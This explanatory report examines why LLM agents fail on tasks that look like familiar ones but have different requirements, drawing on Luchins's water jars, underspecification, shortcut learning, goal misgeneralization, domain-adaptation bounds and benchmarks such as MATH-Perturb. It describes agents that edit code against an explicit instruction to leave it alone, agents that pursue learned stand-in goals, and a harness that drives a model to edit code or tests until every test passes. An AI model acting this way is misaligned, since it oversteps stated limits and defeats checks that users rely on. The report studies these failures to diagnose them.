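# Why LLM agents fail on tasks that look familiar but require something different

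## What it means for two tasks to look alike and require different things

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned, from a large amount of text, to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent uses such a model for jobs that take several steps. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then picks the next action. People use agents to repair software, book flights, search the web and handle customer requests. An agent that does one of these jobs well can still fail at another that looks almost the same. It often fails by competently doing what the earlier job called for, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability.

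### The parts of an agent and one step of its loop

*Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes an agent as a "backbone" model with three units around it. The model reads the instructions and plans. A perception unit turns web pages, files or sensor readings into something the model can use. A tool unit executes the calls the model writes, from adding numbers on a calculator to moving a robot. A memory unit keeps the thoughts, actions and observations of the current session, and sometimes documents or records from earlier ones. The software around the model (prompts, tools, control loop, checks) is called the harness. Memory is worth treating separately because it changes with use. The agent also receives a task description, the text in which somebody states what they want.

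An agent built to fix bugs might receive a report that a date function returns the wrong day in leap years. At each step, the harness assembles one long text containing the standing instructions, a description of every tool, any memories or skills that seem relevant (a skill is a procedure the agent saved from an earlier task), the bug report, and a record of the session so far. The model reads this text and writes a call, such as one to run the project's tests. The harness runs the tests, trims the output, adds it to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model marks the job as finished or a check in the harness stops it.

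The task description is a small part of what the model reads. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, writes that an agent in a harness "never starts from a blank slate", since every call includes tool results, skills and system prompts. Trimming this input is risky too. Zhang and colleagues note that a perception unit that compresses what it passes on can lose details the model needed to act safely or correctly.

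### Fixing a bug and reproducing it

Now a maintainer sends the same agent the same bug report, but asks it to write a test that reproduces the bug and to leave the code alone. The repository, the tools and nearly all of the wording are the same. The repair job succeeds when every test passes, whereas the reproduction job succeeds when the new test fails because of the bug and will pass once somebody has fixed the bug.

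An agent that works as it did before finds the fault, edits the date function, sees all the tests pass and reports success. Even if the fix is flawless, the maintainer still has no test, and the code no longer shows the bug.

A requirement is a condition that the result or the agent's conduct must meet, whether or not the task description states it. "Leave the code alone" is a stated requirement. The maintainer may never think to write down another requirement, that the test must fail because of the leap-year bug and not because of a typo in the test. Surface similarity is likeness in wording, tools, setting or format, not in what counts as success. The source task is the one that developers built or trained the agent for, or that it has already done. The target task is the one it then receives. In this example, the source and target are about as similar on the surface as they can be, but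 their requirements conflict.

Tasks that look alike can also differ in requirements other than the goal. The right-hand column below gives variants of the leap-year job, any of which a user could request in almost the same words.

| What differs | Fixing the bug | A job that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | All tests pass | A new test fails because of the bug |
| Prohibitions | Any file is open to edits | Only the test folder is |
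| What a tool does | "Run" works on a throwaway copy | "Run" works on the live database |
| Acceptable error | A clumsy patch is fine, since a reviewer will tidy it | The patch goes straight to users |
| Who bears the cost | The developer who asked, and who can undo it | A colleague whose unsaved work the edit overwrites |
| When to stop or ask | Stop when the tests pass | Ask first if the report fits two different faults |

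A task description usually gives some indication of the goal and of what is prohibited, but usually no sign that the work would burden a colleague. An agent may be unable to detect a change in what a tool does until the tool returns something odd, which is why some experimenters swap an agent's tools without notice.

### Two opposite errors

Negative transfer means worse results on the target task because of training, tuning or experience on the source task. The term comes from the psychology of learning. Bassok (2003), in *Analogical Transfer in Problem Solving*, uses it for cases where people recall an old solution, try to apply it to a problem that is not analogous, and waste effort or get a wrong answer. If the bug-fixing agent fails to deliver a test, the reason may be that it could never write tests. To show negative transfer, somebody has to compare it with the same agent without the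 bug-fixing experience. Many reports of agents "overgeneralising" lack that comparison.

Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the situations an agent met in training or tuning and those it meets now. Many such shifts don't change what the task requires. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent fine-tuned (trained further on demonstrations or rewards) only on the website of Delta, an American airline, which then has to book on the site of Frontier, a budget carrier. The page layout, price structure, seat selection and payment all change, but travellers still want the same thing. In the repository example, the page hardly changes, but the maintainer wants the opposite of what was wanted before. Learning theorists have formal ways to distinguish these kinds of shift.

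An agent that edits the date function when the maintainer asked for a test has reused a method that no longer fits. We focus here on this error, but it is hard to treat separately from the failure to reuse a method that still fits, as when an agent that can book a flight on Delta's site flounders on Frontier's. Anything that makes an agent readier to fall back on what worked before should make the first error more likely and the second less likely. Treating every request as new would have the opposite effect.

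Overall scores don't show the difference. Zhang and colleagues define generalizability as consistently high performance across varied instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially those absent from the agent's fine-tuning data. By that definition, neither agent is general enough. Researchers have claimed generalizability for agents that move objects around various indoor rooms, for agents that do so indoors and outdoors, and for agents that handle a mixture of web tasks, but these claims are not comparable. The survey's main proposal is to specify the scope of each claim by placing it in a hierarchy of domains, sub-domains and tasks, such as the web, travel and ticket booking. The upper levels could follow the North American Industry Classification System, an official list of industries. The lower ones could follow Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks sorted by the user's intent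 (booking, purchasing), its object (flights, products) and its conditions (dates, preferences).

This hierarchy would make much of the discussion more precise, but it classifies tasks mostly by subject matter, which the two leap-year jobs share. Both would fall under software maintenance, separated only at the lowest level by intent and conditions, if at all. Closeness in the hierarchy therefore gives little assurance that an old method still fits. One of the survey's own warnings illustrates the problem within trading: a financial agent trained on US market data may apply domestic strategies in foreign markets and break the rules there.

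Zhang and colleagues also distinguish a generalizable framework from a generalizable agent. A framework, roughly a way of building agents, is generalizable if it gives good results in any setting once developers supply fine-tuning data for that setting. The agents built this way need not work outside their own settings. Reports that a framework succeeded in ten fields may therefore describe ten different agents, each of which works in only one field.

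### Luchins's water jars

People make the same error, as Abraham Luchins showed in experiments published in 1942. He asked people to measure out a given amount of water using three unmarked jars. The jar sizes below come from DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)*.

| Problem | A | B | C | Wanted | B − A − 2C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
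| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

In the practice problem, the solver fills B, then pours off enough to fill A once and C twice, leaving 127 − 21 − 6 = 100. The same formula solves several more practice problems. It also solves the "critical" problems that follow, but those have a shorter solution too. The last problem, called the "extinction" problem, has jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The formula gives 76 − 28 − 6 = 42, but filling A and pouring off enough to fill C gives 28 − 3 = 25.

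*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) gives the classic results. After five practice problems, over 80% of participants stuck to the long method on the critical problems, and 64% failed the extinction problem. In a control group that had skipped the practice, only 5% failed it. The difference is evidence of negative transfer, because practice made an easy problem hard. Luchins called the effect *Einstellung*, German for a mental set. In a 1950 abstract reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, he and Edith Luchins feared that "the habit masters the individual", and reported that their attempts to prevent or weaken the effect had mostly failed.

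Luchins held that practice beyond one problem made no difference, but offered no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 undergraduates 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. With no practice, 95% solved the extinction problem. After 20 practice problems 75% did, and after 40 only 43%. Yet students with more practice were faster at the practised method. Those who had 40 practice problems took 18 seconds on the last one, compared with about 32 seconds for those who had only one.

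The groups were small, with about 13 students each, and one result conflicts with the classic figures. After five practice problems, all of Crooks and McNeil's students solved the extinction problem, which most of Luchins's participants failed. Crooks and McNeil excluded anyone who had heard of the puzzle, so prior knowledge of it does not explain their students' better results. The direction of the effect looks reliable, but its size evidently depends on who takes part and how, so the 64% should not be treated as a fixed rate for people in general.

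Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, a master's thesis at McGill University, objected to the critical problems on the grounds that a practised person can use the long method in a few seconds, while looking for a shortcut would probably take longer. Sticking with the long method is then a reasonable choice. This seems right, but it doesn't apply to the extinction problem, where the long method gives 42 and the experimenter wanted 25. Likewise, when agents reuse a familiar method, sometimes it is merely roundabout and sometimes it breaks a requirement.

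Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet made a tighter comparison using chess in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*. They showed strong players a position with a famous five-move checkmate and a less familiar three-move one, and asked for the shortest mate. Half of the International Masters found the three-move mate, as did 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the weakest of the three groups. When the experimenters moved one piece so that the famous mate no longer worked, every player found the three-move mate, which shows that they had the ability all along. The two positions are close to a minimal pair, meaning two test cases that are identical except for one requirement. Unlike many of Luchins's participants, these experts recovered once the old method stopped working, but they took 78 seconds on average, versus 37 for comparable players who had not seen the first position.

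The players said they were looking for a shorter solution, but recordings of their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the mate they had already found.

### Surface and structure

In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) call a feature of a problem structural if it plays a causal role in reaching the goal, and a surface feature if it does not. This definition suits agents as well as people. In their example, a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different sides. The same solution works if the tumour is replaced by a fortress and the rays by soldiers, because only surface features have changed. If the doctor has only one ray machine, however, the solution no longer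 works, though hardly a word of the puzzle has changed. Adding "Leave the code alone" to an agent's task is a structural change of the same kind.

Holyoak and Koh propose that each feature a new problem shares with a remembered one adds a little activation to the memory, and that enough activation brings it to mind. Both surface and structural features contribute. Ideally, people would rely on structural features alone, but someone new to a problem does not yet understand it well enough to identify them. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus likewise conclude from earlier studies that superficial similarities often remind people of a past case, sometimes without any structural similarity.

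The best-known experiments in this area study the opposite error, which is failing to see that two tasks that look different can be solved the same way. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had students memorise a story in which a general takes a fortress by sending small groups down many roads at once. They then asked the students how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. With a hint that one of the stories they had read might help, 11 of 12 thought of aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Without the hint, only 3 of 15 did, because the medical problem does not look like the military one.

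The same paper contains a lesser-known example of misplaced reuse. In another experiment, the students first had to solve the general's problem themselves, and 24 of them proposed sending small groups one after another down a single road. Of those, 10 then suggested spreading the rays out over time, which cannot work because the healthy tissue would receive the same total dose as the tumour. Only 3 of the other 21 students suggested this. Gick and Holyoak cautioned that they had asked for every idea that came to mind, so some students may not have believed in theirs.

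Experts and novices have trouble with different kinds of changes to a task. Bilalić and colleagues (2008) describe a study by Frensch and Sternberg in which people played bridge against a computer under altered rules. Changes to the game's deep structure troubled experts more than novices, while changes to its appearance troubled novices more. The experts still played better overall. Bilalić and colleagues object that bridge with new rules is a new game, in which nobody is an expert yet. That is fair as a point about expertise, and it also describes the bug-fixing agent's situation well, because the maintainer's request is effectively a new task in which the agent is not yet an expert.

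None of this shows that agents go wrong for the reasons people do. Even within psychology, Bilalić and colleagues left open whether the pull on attention they recorded in chess players also explains the water-jar results. An agent has more places where an old method can persist. It may be in the model's weights after fine-tuning, in a saved skill, or in the record of the current session. The failure may also come from the harness rather than the model. If the harness keeps the loop running until every test passes, the maintainer's failing test can never count as finished, and almost any model will end up editing either the code or the test. The log would look the same as if the model had applied an old method out of habit.

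Researchers have also adapted psychologists' tests of rigid habits for language models. Ye's test, for agents whose reliable tools change without warning, follows the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes partway through, unannounced. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025), three models that are now old (two versions of Llama 3.1, and GPT-4o) solved problems in mathematical equivalence with and without worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised accuracy and left the number of steps to the answer unchanged, although by analogy with the jars they might have done harm. The study nonetheless reports a mental set, because the models needed several steps where people can manage with one. This is weak evidence, since Shulman had already excused people for taking a long route to a right answer.

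## Theories of why success on one task does not carry over to another

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the bug-fixing agent on ten thousand recorded repairs. In each recording, a programmer reads a bug report, finds the fault, edits the code and stops once the tests pass. Training adjusts the model until its actions match the programmers'. The result is a policy, a rule that determines the agent's next action from what it has read so far.

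At least two policies match the recordings perfectly:

- Work out from the task description what the maintainer wants, then do that.
- Find the fault, then edit the code until the tests pass.

Every maintainer in the recordings wanted a repair, so both policies choose the same action at every recorded step. They choose differently only when someone asks for a failing test and no changes to the code. Adding ten thousand more recordings of repairs would not help distinguish them, since both policies would fit those too.

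D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new examples of the kind used in training. Developers usually test a model on such examples, which they get by setting aside a random share of the data. In this case the test examples are new repairs, and both policies pass.

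D'Amour and colleagues separate this from a structural mismatch, where the wrong policy scores higher in training than the right one. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they already thought were cancerous, so the ink helped predict the diagnosis, and a network that ignored it would have scored worse. The repair recordings would have a structural mismatch if some maintainers had asked programmers only to reproduce the bug and the programmers had fixed it anyway. Ignoring the description would then match the data better than following it.

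### Shortcuts, confused causes and unintended goals

Much of the early evidence came from image recognition. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many failures under the name shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on new examples similar to the training data but fails on examples that differ systematically from it. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. It learned position, and did no better than guessing when the shapes were moved.

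Nothing in the training pictures could have shown that the intended rule was based on shape. A convolutional network would have avoided this particular shortcut because it responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears. When several rules fit the training data, the learner's built-in preferences, called its inductive bias, determine which one it learns.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how a model that learns from demonstrations can perform worse when given more information, because some of that information is an effect of the action but looks like its cause. In one example, a network learns to drive by copying a person, from a camera view that includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the recordings by braking when the light is on, but on the road it then has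 no reason to brake for a pedestrian. With the dashboard masked, it learns to drive well.

De Haan and colleagues found the same symptom in driving experiments that Wang and colleagues had run in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Networks that also received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations better than networks without them. But they drove worse, scoring 145 for distance driven against the other networks' 269 and having 6.5 collisions against 3.4. An LLM agent's record of its session is full of its own past actions, so the agent could likewise learn to rely on its history. If programmers in the recordings nearly always edit a file soon after opening it, the fact that the file is open predicts the edit about as well as the maintainer's request does.

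Robotics researchers still struggle to make success on one task carry over to another. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning", but notes that some researchers instead blame the feedback from an agent's own actions. Its examples include robots that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. One proposed explanation is that dense visual input overrides a sparse instruction. This evidence is about robots and does not show that the same happens in LLM agents, although an LLM agent's task description is also a small part of a long input.

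Even correct rewards don't remove the ambiguity. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game where the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

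*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) supplied the name and a broader definition. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it could do the intended task in the new setting but instead behaves in a way consistent with some other goal it might have learned in training. "Could" means that a little tuning or a better prompt would be enough. The definition excludes plain incompetence, so it fits the agent that could have written the test the maintainer wanted but repaired the date function instead.

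"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" describes a test of Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked dialogues about expressions such as j + o − 6, in which the computer asks for the two unknown values and then gives the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", although its instructions were to answer once it knew all the values. Every example had required it to ask a question first, so none showed it when to answer immediately. Gopher is several generations old, and a current model would be unlikely to fail on 6 + 2, but a developer can cause the same kind of error with any set of examples that all require the same first step.

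Such training includes no cases where pursuing the intended goal leads to different results from pursuing its stand-in. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these cases "distinguishing." In one of its games, the agent earns reward by opening chests and spends a key on each. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that aims to collect keys does nearly as well as one that aims to open chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it wastes time collecting more keys than it can use. Both goals fit every recorded repair, but a single request for a reproduction would distinguish them.

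### A bound on the error in the target task

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a policy trained on one task can do on another. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as "should the agent edit the code now?" A policy's source error is the share of inputs from the source task that it answers wrongly, and its target error is the same for the target task. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow:

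target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The distance d compares the source and target inputs without using the right answers. Any two policies the model could learn disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of policies, is ½d. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single policy can reach.

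The proof compares the trained policy with the best joint policy, which is the one that reaches λ. On the target task, the trained policy can be wrong only where the best joint policy is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

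Surface similarity makes d small, and conflicting requirements make λ large. Suppose the harness has removed the task description from the input, so that repair jobs and reproduction jobs look identical. Then d is zero. On 80% of inputs, the correct action for both jobs is to keep looking for the fault without editing yet. On the other 20%, the agent should edit for a repair but not for a reproduction. Any policy is wrong for one of the two jobs on each of those inputs, so its error rates on the two jobs add up to at least 20%. The lowest achievable sum is λ, which here is 20%. For a policy that is perfect on repairs, the bound limits the error on reproductions to at most 0 + 0 + 20%, and the actual error is also 20%.

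Averaging over decisions understates the damage, because a single edit to the date function spoils the reproduction job even if the other nine decisions in the session were right.

Ben-David and colleagues expected the right answers to differ little between tasks in practice. In one of their examples, a spam filter moves to a new user, and people mostly agree about what is spam. That assumption fails when a familiar-looking task requires a different answer. The distance between source and target inputs is also easier to check than λ. A developer can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, roughly by training a classifier to tell source from target, but estimating λ requires the right answers for the target task. A team that checks only whether new requests resemble old ones is measuring surface similarity, so it can miss a change in the right answers.

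Engineers sometimes go further and train a model to represent source and target inputs similarly, to shrink d. This can be insufficient when no single policy does well on both tasks (*A survey on domain adaptation theory*, 2020), and it can also raise λ (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). For example, a representation that blurred the difference between "fix" and "reproduce" would raise λ.

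### When the task description is part of the input

Agents normally do receive the description. One policy can then handle both jobs correctly by editing only when the description asks for a repair, so λ drops to zero. But the two jobs' inputs are no longer identical. A policy that uses the description and one that ignores it agree on every repair but disagree on 20% of reproduction inputs, so ½d is now at least 20%.

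| Policy, perfect on repairs | ½d | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description in the input | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Description present, policy ignores it | At least 20% | 0 | At least 20% | 20% |
| Description present, policy uses it | At least 20% | 0 | At least 20% | 0 |

The bound is the same for the last two rows because it depends only on the source error and the tasks, and both policies have zero source error. Training on repairs alone cannot distinguish the two policies either. Every description in the recordings is a request for a repair, so a policy can ignore the description without increasing its error.

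Mixing in a few other jobs changes this. If 2% of the training decisions come from reproduction jobs, the policy that ignores the description gets a fifth of those wrong, or 0.4% of all training decisions. The penalty is small, but the policy that uses the description avoids it. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made agents much better at pursuing it. The levels already varied widely in layout, which had not helped. Although 2% may not be enough elsewhere, the result suggests that a little variation in the relevant feature can help more than a lot of variation in others.

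Before it sees any repairs, an LLM has also learned to follow many kinds of instructions, so it already tends to use the description. Ten thousand repairs do nothing to reinforce that habit, and whether the model then relies less on the description is an empirical question. Training on many different jobs would reinforce the habit, but it may also favour a broader strategy, such as seeking whatever earns reward.

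### Why safe conduct may transfer less well than ability

Even an agent that uses the task description must work out the right behavior from a description it has never seen. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this is inherently harder when the behavior must be safe.

In their formalism, an environment has states, observations, actions and a set of possible tasks, each with its own reward. At every step the agent chooses an action based on the task, its current observation, and its past observations and actions. Safety can mean staying out of a set of banned states (risk avoidance) or still doing well when something disturbs the environment (risk handling). A student learns to copy a teacher on some tasks, and the researchers measure how far its actions depart from the teacher's on other tasks. They do this with a safe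 teacher and with an "unsafe" teacher that pursues the task and ignores safety. They compare copying errors instead of rewards because safety requirements change how much reward is attainable.

Their theorem is about how sharply the right behaviour changes when the task changes. The Lipschitz constant of a function is its greatest steepness, meaning the largest ratio of the change in output to the change in input over all pairs of inputs. For f(x) = 3x, it is 3. A learner that has seen a steep function at a few points can be very wrong about its values between them.

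The theorem covers linear control, where the state x is a list of numbers and

next state = Ax + Bu + Dw

Here u is the agent's action, w is a disturbance, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. Each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix R, which prices the actions, is fixed. The matrix Q, which prices deviations of the state, is the task. The best action is always some matrix K(Q) times the state. K_unsafe(Q) gives the best expected result under random noise, and K_safe(Q) gives the best result against the worst disturbance of limited total size. Under some technical conditions,

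Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

where Lip is the Lipschitz constant, ‖·‖ is the size of a matrix, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the extremes of A, B and R line up. With values from one of the paper's simulations (‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1, α = 0.9), the factor is 0.243/‖A‖. If ‖A‖ is 0.05, the safe controller is at least 4.9 times as steep as the ordinary one. If ‖A‖ is 0.35, the factor is 0.7, which doesn't guarantee that it is steeper at all. In simulations the safe controller was consistently steeper anyway, even in systems that broke the theorem's conditions.

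The factor can be arbitrarily large, as Slutzky and colleagues stress, but this is less alarming than it sounds. The proof bounds the ordinary controller's steepness by an amount proportional to ‖A‖, so when ‖A‖ is tiny, the ordinary controller hardly changes from task to task. The ratio then becomes very large because its denominator is close to zero, not because safe control has become highly sensitive.

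The experiments go beyond linear systems. In one, a small neural network steers a simulated quadcopter to a target position. The safe teacher either avoids 25 forbidden cubes or withstands a push of up to a fifth of the craft's weight. The student trains on 30 targets and is tested on 10 new ones. In another, the student is an LLM, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with only one billion parameters. It creates and updates records in customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to track clients. It trains on 24 kinds of job and is tested on 6 new ones. Its teacher is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with or without seven safety rules in the prompt, such as warning the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number that doesn't have ten digits.

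| Setting | Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 0.02% | 40% |
| Linear control | Unsafe | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Quadcopter | Safe (avoids cubes) | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | Safe (withstands pushes) | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| CRM software | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| CRM software | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

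For linear control and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action. For the CRM software, it is the share of actions that don't exactly match the teacher's. In every setting, the students copy both kinds of teacher about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new tasks they copy the safe teacher much worse than the other. The CRM result is the most relevant to this report because the ability to fill in the forms carried over almost intact, while the safe conduct that went with it did not.

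The theorem may not explain that result, though. The safe teacher had the seven rules in its prompt, but the student never saw them and had to infer them from demonstrations. It may be hard to tell "warn before saving personal data" from "warn before saving these particular forms" after seeing 24 kinds of job. This underspecification would produce the same gap even if similar tasks always required similar safe conduct. Giving the student the rules would help separate the two explanations and would be closer to how companies deploy agents.

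Exact matching may also inflate the safe student's error rate, since a warning in different words counts as an error and only the safe teacher has to issue the required warnings. It can't explain all of the difference between the students, because the safe student did nearly as well as the other on familiar jobs. Still, the figures measure departures from the teacher, not broken rules. Nobody has measured a Lipschitz constant for the CRM agent, which would first require a way to measure the distance between two task descriptions. The constant would depend on the distance measure chosen, because "fix this" and "reproduce this" are close as strings of text but far apart as requests.

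The experiment is decent evidence that learning to copy safe behaviour on some tasks doesn't ensure safe behaviour on others, at least for a small model that never sees the rules. It is weak evidence that safety is inherently harder for LLM agents.

### What an agent that adapts must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an agent that copes with changed conditions must have a causal model of its environment. Such a model predicts what would happen if somebody changed part of the environment, as well as which things tend to occur together. In the repair recordings, passing tests and sound code occur together. A causal model would also include the fact that fixing the code makes the tests pass, but deleting the tests does not fix the code.

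The theorem applies to an agent that makes a single decision towards a known goal. The environment is then altered, for example by fixing a variable at some value or shifting an object's position, either with certainty or with some probability. If the agent decides optimally under every such alteration, then for almost all such problems, an observer who knows the goal and sees only the agent's choices can reconstruct the causes of everything that affects the goal, along with their probabilities. The proof uses mixtures of alterations in varying proportions to find the exact mixture at which the agent's choice changes. The probabilities can be calculated from these mixtures. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction has a small error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

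So an agent that relies on a shortcut can't be robust to all such changes, and the "run to the right" shortcut fails once the coin moves. This is consistent with underspecification, because Richens and Everitt show what a robust agent must contain, not that any given training will produce one. Recordings of a single task may not hold enough information to build one.

The theorem also doesn't cover the leap-year example. It assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which holds for labelling a picture but not for editing a repository. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by its title, extends the claim to agents "even under mediation", meaning decisions that work through the environment. More importantly, Richens and Everitt consider changes to the environment but not to the goal, which is what the maintainer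 has changed.

Their converse result does cover new goals. Given an accurate causal model and a stated goal, one can work out the best policy, again for decisions that don't affect the environment. By analogy, an agent that understands how code, bugs and tests affect one another has much of what it needs to write the failing test, once it knows that this is the job. It has to learn that from the description or the maintainer, however much it knows about the repository.

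### Which policy training picks

The theorems above establish that no policy that ignores the description can do both jobs, and that repairs alone can't show which policy an agent has learned. But they don't predict which policy an agent will learn, such as whether it will follow colour or shape when either would work in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose colour over shape, going for the gem 89% of the time.

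Chance also affects whether success carries over. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary settings such as the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random starting point. The copies did equally well on ordinary tests but differed on tests of specific behaviour. A developer can similarly train several copies of the bug-fixing agent and ask each to reproduce a bug. If only some edit the code, the training recordings did not determine which behaviour the agent would learn. If all of them edit it, the cause may be a mismatch in the recordings or a preference that all the copies share, and the developer has to examine the data to tell which.

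The percentages in the worked example also may not hold for real agents. Ben-David and colleagues assume that inputs are independent of one another, but an agent's first wrong edit changes what it reads afterwards. An agent's actual error rate has to be measured by running it.

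## Experiments that change the requirement and keep everything else

A minimal pair of tasks, identical except for the requirement, can show whether an agent uses its task description. With the leap-year bug, a tester would ask the agent to repair the date function in one run and to write a test that reproduces the bug in another. If the agent repairs the function both times, an unfamiliar repository or a broken tool can't explain the second result, because the agent completed the repair with the same repository and tools in the first run.

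*One Word, Different Action* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, names the two abilities that such a test needs to check. Let a\*(x, s) be the correct action for instruction x in physical state s. If x⁺ is a rewording that leaves the task the same, then

a\*(x, s) = a\*(x⁺, s)

and the robot should do what it did before, which the benchmark calls decision invariance. If x⁻ is an edit that changes a requirement, then

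a\*(x, s) ≠ a\*(x⁻, s)

and the robot should do something else, which is decision sensitivity. Testing only one of them is misleading. An agent that ignores its instructions altogether is perfectly invariant, and one that changes course at every rewording can look sensitive.

An agent may fail the changed task because it reused the old method, because the new requirement is harder to meet, or by chance, since models don't give the same answer every time. Looking at what the agent did helps distinguish these causes. Repairing the date function is evidence of reuse, whereas writing a test with a typo in it is not. Several of the experiments below report mainly scores, so they are weaker evidence of reuse than they first appear.

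### Mathematics problems with one condition changed

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem. The original method still works on the simple version, which often changes only the numbers, but not on the hard version, where the edit is similarly small. Both versions have a different answer from the original, so a model can't score by reciting the old one. The hard versions look like their sources. When Huang and colleagues used each one to search the 279 originals, the right original nearly always came first.

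All 18 models scored lower on the hard versions than on the originals. These four were among the better known (figures are percentages correct):

| Model | Original | Old method works | Old method fails | Old method fails, original solution shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 43.0 |
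| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 49.5 |

The paper's headline figures are drops of 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini, measured from the simple versions. Measured from the originals, the drops are 15.8 and 14.3 points.

These drops don't measure blind reuse, because the PhD students were told to make the hard versions require deeper mathematics. A model that read every word carefully would probably lose points too. The wrong answers are better evidence of reuse. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The probability that the three sat in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, they present in a specific order, and the first must have sat beside the second and the second beside the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which reduces the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5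 Sonnet reasoned that all three must sit consecutively and answered 1/12. It solved the problem in half of 20 repeated runs, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods that the models applied without checking whether they still fitted. If they inspected 20 errors for each model, o1-mini's 40% is eight problems, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. o1-mini recited a memorised answer less often. Of its 60 errors on the hard versions, 9 gave the answer to the original problem, which was not in the prompt.

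The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped a lot on the simple versions, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 58.4% to 83.2%. On the hard versions, most models gained less than five points. For o1-mini, 24 wrong answers became right and 24 right answers became wrong. Huang and colleagues attribute the new errors to the old solution misleading the model.

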